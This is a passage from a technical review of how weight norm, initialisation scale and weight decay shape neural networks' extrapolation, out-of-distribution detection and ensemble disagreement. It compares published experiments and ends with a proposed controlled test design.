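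The timing of weight decay also had a large effect and could change which rule a network learned. Ali applied the same total decay during different 5,000-step periods of 20,000-step runs. Accuracy on the new pairs was 15% when decay covered the first 5,000 steps, 93% when it covered the next 5,000 and 74% when it covered the last 5,000. Constant decay throughout training gave 91%.

Starting the first window 400 steps later raised accuracy from 15% to 93%, which Ali takes as evidence of a sharp boundary near the start of training. But all the windows were the same length, so the later window also ended 400 steps later. Decay throughout training worked even though it began at step 0, so the extra steps after step 5,000 may matter more than the ones omitted at the start.

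Ali also reports limits to these findings. On modular arithmetic, well-tuned constant decay worked five times faster than decay in a window. On SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, his two-layer transformers failed under every decay schedule. Zhang and colleagues had found that small starting weights and strong decay helped on SCAN, but they held out a different command and used a larger model.

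### New combinations and inputs outside the range

These experiments test new combinations of familiar parts. In Zhang and colleagues' task, every number from 20 to 99 and all four operations appear in training, but the researchers hold out some of the finite set of possible combinations. Ali's task combines 64 pairs of operations with 16 symbols, which gives 1,024 possible inputs. The network needs a rule to get the held-out combinations right, but it doesn't have to process a number larger than any it has seen.

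Zhang and colleagues considered training on one range of numbers and testing on another, but judged this impractical because their transformer assigns each number its own list of trainable weights instead of taking its numerical value as input. If 120 never appears in training, its weights receive no useful gradient, as with the unused input in the linear model, so the network cannot learn what 120 means.

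The 2025 study also included an addition task with numbers from 0 to 999. The training data excluded all sums in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600, about 4% of the table. Small starting weights or strong decay generally gave correct answers on the excluded sums, while the opposite settings led to some errors. This tests a gap inside the training range, since the training data included both smaller and larger numbers.

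*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) found two algorithms in transformers trained to sort lists, a two-stage one that also works on lists longer than any in training and a single-stage one that doesn't. Nearly every network learned the single-stage algorithm when the starting weights in both layers were very large, while each algorithm appeared about half the time when they were very small. The outcome was hard to predict at intermediate scales, where some values favoured the two-stage algorithm and others consistently favoured the single-stage one.

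The sorting results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that very large starting weights are harmful, but they don't support the idea that shrinking the weights reliably leads to the better rule. The relative scale of the two layers also influenced which algorithm emerged, and a single norm for the whole network doesn't measure that.

### Fixing the norm during training

Changing the starting weights or the weight decay alters the whole course of training, so the resulting networks differ in more than their final norm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) controlled the norm directly by rescaling all the weights to their original norm after each training step. They repeated this at many norms and recorded the loss reached at each one.

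In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network with five inputs and two hidden layers to imitate another network of the same design from 100 examples. The training loss followed an L-shaped curve, high at small norms and close to zero from about the standard starting norm upwards. The test loss followed a U-shaped curve, lowest near the standard norm and higher on both sides. They call the favourable range of norms the Goldilocks zone.

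The two curves suggest an explanation for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. A network with a large starting norm quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training data and predicts poorly elsewhere. If the training loss is then negligible, weight decay slowly shrinks the norm until it enters the favourable range. With a starting norm w₀, a favourable norm w_c and a decay of γ per unit of training time, this takes

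t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

If the norm starts at twice the favourable value and decay removes 0.01% of it per step, the delay is about 6,900 steps. Ten times as much decay shortens it to about 690.

Liu and colleagues tested this with ordinary training, in which the norm could change. Networks that started at half the standard norm generalised quickly regardless of weight decay. Networks that started at twice the standard norm failed to generalise without decay, generalised late with weak decay, and generalised sooner with strong decay. Decay hardly affected how long the networks took to fit the training data, but the time they took to predict new data was inversely proportional to it, as the formula implies.

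Liu and colleagues produced similar delays on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 training images. With more images, the networks generalised across a wider range of weight norms, and the delay shrank or disappeared. The effect was weaker for film reviews and molecules. For molecules, tripling the starting weights delayed generalisation, but the test loss eventually dropped even without weight decay. They infer that some other feature of training had a regularising effect.

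Constraining the norm gives more direct evidence about its effect than comparing decay settings, but it doesn't show that a large norm itself causes poor predictions. Many solutions can have the same norm, and fixing the norm doesn't determine which one training finds. In a ReLU network, compensated rescaling can turn any good solution into an equally good one with a larger norm. The right-hand side of the U therefore describes the solutions that training finds at large norms, and better ones may exist at those norms.

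The test data in these experiments also came from the same source as the training data, so the U-shaped curve describes predictions between and around the training examples. The best norm for extrapolation could be different. The poor results at large norms do fit the theory of lazy training, in which larger starting weights enlarge the random part of the outputs.

### Language models

Researchers working on larger models have mostly studied whether smaller weights improve performance. In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. They mainly compared two models of each size, one with the usual starting weights and weak weight decay, and one with smaller starting weights and ten times as much decay.

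Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the second group scored 4.6 points higher at 0.9 billion parameters and 3.4 points higher at 2.4 billion. The largest gains were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where scores rose from 21.8 to 40.2 in the smaller model and from 52.8 to 63.8 in the larger one. One score fell slightly in the larger model. Because the starting weights and the decay changed together, these comparisons cannot separate their effects.

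Hang and colleagues varied weight decay and initial scale separately in models with 180 million parameters. With strong decay, final norms were similarly small at every initial scale, but with weak or no decay, smaller starting weights led to smaller final norms. Models with smaller norms tended to score higher. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, because both settings also affect training in other ways, partly through layer normalisation and the effective learning rate. Very small starting weights caused sudden jumps in the training loss of large models, so Hang and colleagues reduced the initial scale only modestly in the 2.4-billion-parameter model and added extra normalisation.

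In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models adapt after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay strengths, then trained each one further on a specific task and measured its performance on that task.

| Model | Pretraining text, tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay for later reasoning tasks |
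|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every row, the weight decay that worked best for later tasks was above the common default of 0.1. In four of the five rows, it was above the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss, so a model that predicted text slightly worse could still adapt better. Han and colleagues also report that stronger decay reduced overfitting to the pretraining data and made the model's internal features easier to separate with linear classifiers.

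Some of their scores do involve varied outputs. For each reasoning problem, they drew 16 random answers from a model and recorded, for example, whether any was correct. These answers vary because they are randomly sampled from one network at one input, not because the inputs or networks differ.

None of these language-model results measures output variability on OOD text. They don't show whether a model with smaller weights makes more similar predictions for different unfamiliar passages, or whether separately trained copies make more similar predictions for the same passage. They also don't show whether the model's predictions move towards the OCS, which for a language model would be the overall frequency of each token in the training text. Benchmark scores are not enough to determine any of this, because a model can become more accurate while its outputs become more or less varied.

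## How the tests differ and what a fair test requires

Most of the experiments so far cover only part of the question. The table compares the eight cases by design.

| Case | What changed the weights | Output quantity | Move away from the data | Architecture and loss | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide networks, Lee and colleagues | Initialisation scale, in theory | Variability across networks and across inputs | Any input outside the training set | ReLU, squared error | Larger starting weights increase both |
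| One-input networks, Savarese and colleagues | Choosing the smallest norm that fits | Slope of one network's output | Beyond the last data point | One hidden ReLU layer, squared error | The smallest norm often gives a sloping line |
| DARE, de Mathelin and colleagues | Reward for large weights | Disagreement mixed with predicted noise or extreme outputs | Altered traffic images, other image datasets | Fully connected ReLU, Gaussian likelihood or squared error | Larger weights usually improve the scores |
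| Weight-entropy maximisation | Wider spread around fixed average weights | Disagreement mixed with predicted noise | Held-out parts of tabular data, altered traffic images | Fully connected ReLU, Gaussian likelihood | Wider spread improves detection |
| SNGP, Liu and colleagues | Cap on spectral norms | One network's uncertainty, based on feature distance | Other image datasets, out-of-scope chatbot requests | Residual networks and BERT, cross-entropy | The cap helps if the output layer responds to distance |
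| Drift, Kang and colleagues | Nothing | Distance from the OCS | Corruption, new styles, new patients or reviewers | Convolutional networks and DistilBERT, three losses | Outputs grow more alike |
| Layer normalisation, Ziomek and colleagues | Nothing (normalisation on or off) | Average output in theory, accuracy in practice | Larger inputs, larger proteins, an unseen group | Fully connected ReLU, squared error | Normalisation bounds the average output |
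| Bracket strings, Li and colleagues | Weight decay | Rule each network follows | Strings on which the rules disagree | Small transformers, true-or-false labels | Decay makes networks more consistent, but the rule depends on depth |

### Which results conflict

DARE and the drift experiments are compatible, although they seem to disagree most. If ordinary networks all drift towards the same constant, an ordinary ensemble will show little disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, which is the fault DARE is designed to correct. Kang and colleagues did not measure disagreement between networks, and de Mathelin and colleagues did not measure distance from the OCS, so neither group tested the other's claim.

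Drift to a constant and linear growth are also compatible, because they concern different changes to the input. Ziomek and colleagues suggest another reason for drift in images. With very many input variables, the NTK of a ReLU network is roughly constant until inputs become large. The first layer of their network compares two inputs through x·x′/d + σ_b². For two images of length 1 with 3,072 pixel values, the first term is at most about 0.0003, while the bias term is 1 if σ_b = 1. This explanation is incomplete, because a nearly constant kernel doesn't guarantee nearly constant outputs. A network that fits different targets has to amplify the small differences that remain in the kernel.

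DARE and SNGP both helped networks trained on CIFAR-10 detect that images of house numbers were unlike their training data, even though DARE enlarges weights and SNGP limits them. DARE acted on the fully connected layers at the end of the network and SNGP on the layers that compute the features, so a single network could use both methods.

The experiments on composed rules come closest to a direct conflict, because Zhang et al. and Ali varied the same setting and measured the same kind of success, but disagreed about very small starting weights. Running both tasks for the same number of steps at each scale would test whether Ali's shorter training explains the difference.

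### Other causes of the same result

Incomplete training can look like an effect of weight norm. Suppose linear networks learn y = 2x from starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, and training removes 90% of the starting error. Their outputs at x = 10 then have a standard deviation of 1. If the starting weights vary ten times as much and training takes the same number of steps, the outputs have a standard deviation of 10. The data determine the slope completely, so longer training would remove this variation in both groups.

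Matching accuracy is not enough to rule this out, because two classifiers that are always right can have different cross-entropies. A classifier that gives the right class 60% probability has a cross-entropy of 0.51, while one that gives it 99.9% has a cross-entropy of 0.001.

A different loss function can change the outputs as much as different weights can, so an experiment that changes both needs a control that changes only the loss. In DARE's image tests, changing only the loss produced most of the improvement on digits.

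Weight norm can also change in layers where it has no effect on the network's function. Li and colleagues, studying jumps in the training loss, tracked each layer's norm under four strengths of weight decay. The norms of the two scale-invariant layers, whose outputs are normalised, fell much faster than the norm of the output layer. If decay reduces the norms of two such layers from 10 to 1 each, and that of the output layer from 2 to 1.8, the total norm falls by 84%, from 14.3 to 2.3. Only the 10% change in the output layer directly changes the size of the outputs, so a plot of total norm against output variability would be misleading.

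Softmax can change which of two pairs of networks disagrees more. With two classes, if one network's logit for the first class is 5 higher than for the second and another network's is 50 higher, their probabilities for the first class are 0.993 and almost exactly 1. If the differences in a second pair of networks are −1 and 1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. The second pair disagrees far more in probability, although its logit differences are much closer together.

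Distance from the data depends on how a researcher measures it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. A detector based on feature distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Choosing better features in advance is difficult. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the 32 feature directions that worked best for detecting one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

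The drift experiments measure how unfamiliar a dataset is with a separate pretrained image network, so images can be far from the training data by that measure but close in the features of the network under test. Kang and colleagues caution that distances from the OCS are comparable only between datasets with similar labels. For example, if the average age in the training data is 33 and a test set contains only 33-year-olds, a network that predicts every age correctly matches the OCS for squared error exactly, even though its predictions haven't drifted.

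Testing only a few random starts can hide how much networks vary. If networks split 18 to 12 between two rules, as the one-layer bracket networks did without weight decay, three networks would all follow the same rule 28% of the time, and five would do so 9% of the time. Small groups also give imprecise estimates of spread. For normally distributed outputs, a standard deviation measured from five networks is compatible with a true value between 0.6 and 2.9 times as large. With 20 networks, the range narrows to 0.76 to 1.46 times.

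The usual error bars don't solve this problem. Ziomek and colleagues' one-input plots shade the 95% confidence interval for the average of five networks. That band narrows with more networks, even if individual networks still disagree just as much.

### What AUROC measures

The detection score in most of the earlier tables is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Because it depends only on how the inputs are ranked, it can rise while variability falls. Suppose an ensemble's variances are 1 and 3 at two familiar inputs and 2 and 4 at two OOD inputs. Of the four pairs of one familiar and one OOD input, the OOD input has the higher variance in three, so AUROC is 0.75. If a new training method lowers the familiar variances to 0.5 and 0.8 and halves the OOD variances to 1 and 2, AUROC rises to 1.

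The same trained weights can also produce different AUROCs depending on the uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures of disagreement for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, though according to the paper this can depend on the shift and the set-up. A measure based only on each network's chosen class did worse, because it is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class.

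*Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) uses AUROC on the grounds that more diverse networks should give more diverse predictions on OOD data. Its score is the confidence of the ensemble's average prediction, which can be the same whether the networks disagree or are all unsure. For example, five networks that each give a class 60% have the same average as three that give it 100% and two that give it 0%. The variance across networks is zero in the first group and 0.24 in the second.

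*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) examines ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It concludes that a shift in the average uncertainty of the individual networks drove any change in the ensembles' uncertainty between familiar and OOD images, as well as the changes in disagreement. An ensemble's higher AUROC may therefore reflect behaviour that each member shows on its own.

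Even a perfect OOD detector may not measure uncertainty about the answer. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best possible score for detection is the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of familiar inputs there. That ratio doesn't depend on the labels or on the network's errors. Disagreement between networks is better suited to estimating regret, which is a prediction's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. For squared error and an exact Bayesian posterior, the variance across networks equals the expected regret of their average prediction.

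Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods by both standards, using images with many human labels to estimate the best possible prediction. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they were more distant. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones. Random starts don't explain the mismatch, because the regret rankings from two sets of starts had a correlation of 0.93. The rankings agreed more closely when the task was estimating age from faces, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. A method's success at detection is therefore weak evidence that it identifies large avoidable errors.

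### What likelihood and calibration mix together

With a normal distribution, an error of 1 and a predicted standard deviation of 1 give a negative log-likelihood of 1.42. Doubling both raises it to 2.11, which is worse, although the predicted spread matches the error equally well. A better OOD score can therefore reflect smaller errors rather than a better estimate of uncertainty.

Researchers can remove part of the problem by adjusting each method's confidence before comparing the methods. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) recommends temperature scaling even for ensembles, because log-likelihood comparisons without it may be unfair. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of *DICE* (2021), a method that trains ensemble members to learn different features, the best temperature was 1.49 for a single network, 1.31 for an ensemble of independently trained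 members and 1.11 for DICE. Dividing the logits by these temperatures is the same as shrinking the last layer, so an unadjusted comparison partly measures the size of that layer.

The data used to fit the temperature also matter. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* fits a separate temperature for each dataset and level of corruption, because a temperature fitted on the original images may not suit corrupted ones. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it requires labels for the shifted data, which users usually don't have.

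An ensemble can be well calibrated without any variability. For example, if all its classifiers output the OCS, it is calibrated wherever the mix of labels matches the training data. Calibration scores also don't always agree with other measures. *DICE* reports that calibration scores improve with diversity but rank methods inconsistently, and calibration and likelihood disagreed in DARE's weather test.

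### A test a reader could run

A fair test needs a known target function so that an experimenter can check whether the variation is useful. Paplhám and colleagues built a one-input example with a known function. The function changed rapidly in one region, training points were sparse in another, and noise was strong in a third. The noisy region had the highest expected loss, the sparse region was the easiest to flag as out-of-distribution, and regret was highest wherever the prediction was wrong. The following design uses the same idea but leaves out the noise.

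The one-input dataset has 100 training inputs drawn from two clusters, one between −1 and −0.3 and the other between 0.3 and 1, with targets sin(3x). This leaves a gap between the clusters and empty regions on either side of them. In the two-input dataset, x₁ is drawn evenly between −1 and 1 and x₂ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05, so the data barely vary in the second direction. The targets are sin(3x₁).

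A fair test should also score the two-input networks against a second possible true function, sin(3x₁) + x₂². The training data barely distinguish it from the first, because the extra term averages only 0.0025 there, too little to matter at the training loss suggested below. At x₂ = 3, however, the term adds 9. Variation along x₂ is therefore an error if the first function is the true one, but may be a useful warning if the second is.

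Use a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, a linear output and squared error. Train on all the examples at every step, so that the order of the data adds no randomness. From a common baseline with standard starting weights and no regularisation, change one setting at a time:

- starting weights at half or twice the standard scale;
- weak or strong weight decay;
- a weak or strong reward for large weights.

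With 20 random starts for each of these six settings and the baseline, the test requires 140 small networks per dataset. A fair test would use the same 20 random draws in every setting, multiplied by the chosen scale, so that each network has a direct counterpart in the other groups.

A modified version of DARE's switch can match the training loss across networks. Researchers would take an ordinary training step whenever the loss is above a threshold such as 0.001, and apply only the decay or the reward whenever it is below. In the groups with neither, the weights would stay fixed while the loss is below the threshold. Researchers would run every network for the same number of steps and save each network's weights from the last step at which its loss was within 5% of the threshold. They would report settings that never reach the threshold as failures instead of relaxing it for them.

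After training, evaluate the networks at distances from 0 to 20 from the centre of the data, in both directions for one input and every 15 degrees for two. Plot these quantities separately:

- the variance across the 20 networks at each input;
- each network's variance across directions at a fixed distance, or across a short interval for one input;
- the average absolute output.

A fair test should also plot the squared error against each truth. It should measure usefulness as Paplhám and colleagues do, by accepting the inputs with the lowest uncertainty first and recording the average regret as the accepted share grows. They rescale the area under this curve so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one, which largely separates the quality of the uncertainty from the accuracy of the predictions.

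A fair test requires recording each layer's norm, then measuring the total again after balancing every hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Balancing removes growth that comes only from compensated rescaling. A further control is to rescale the baseline networks, without changing their outputs, until their norms equal those of the rewarded networks. Any difference between the groups must then come from something other than the total norm.

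The next step is to repeat the experiment with layer normalisation after the first linear layer, applying the decay and the reward only to later layers, where they can directly affect the function. The final step is to train the same small network on features from a frozen, pretrained image network, with targets from a known function of those features. Brightened photographs, blurred photographs and images of an unseen class would provide different kinds of shift. The results should be plotted against both distance in pixels and distance in features, because the two may order the images differently.

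### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Variability across networks | Variability across inputs | Output magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large weights preserve disagreement | Rises with the reward and falls with decay, most along x₂ | No clear prediction | Usually rises with the reward |
| Small weights cause drift to a constant | Falls as networks approach the same constant | Falls with decay, mainly at right angles to the data | Approaches that of the OCS |
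| Lazy training preserves the starting function | Rises with initialisation scale | Rises with initialisation scale | Rises, but the average over networks hardly changes |
| Layer normalisation bounds extrapolation | May remain large | Levels off along each ray | Stops growing with distance |

If the reward raises output magnitude but not the variance across networks, DARE's uncertainty comes mainly from extreme outputs that the networks share. If the variance rises but the regret ordering is no better than the baseline's under the second truth, the networks disagree more without giving a better warning.

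The two-input data and the image features are more informative about drift than the one-input data, which have no direction perpendicular to the training inputs. A fair test of whether weight decay brings outputs closer to the OCS must compare networks at the same training loss. If the effect appears only when decay also worsens the fit, weaker fitting is a simpler explanation.

Repeating the test with a loss threshold ten times lower would help distinguish DARE's mechanism from lazy training. In DARE's linear theory, the variance of a weight whose true value is zero is proportional to the loss threshold, so disagreement along x₂ should fall about tenfold. The part of the starting function that remains after lazy training does not depend on the threshold, so the disagreement it causes should hardly change.
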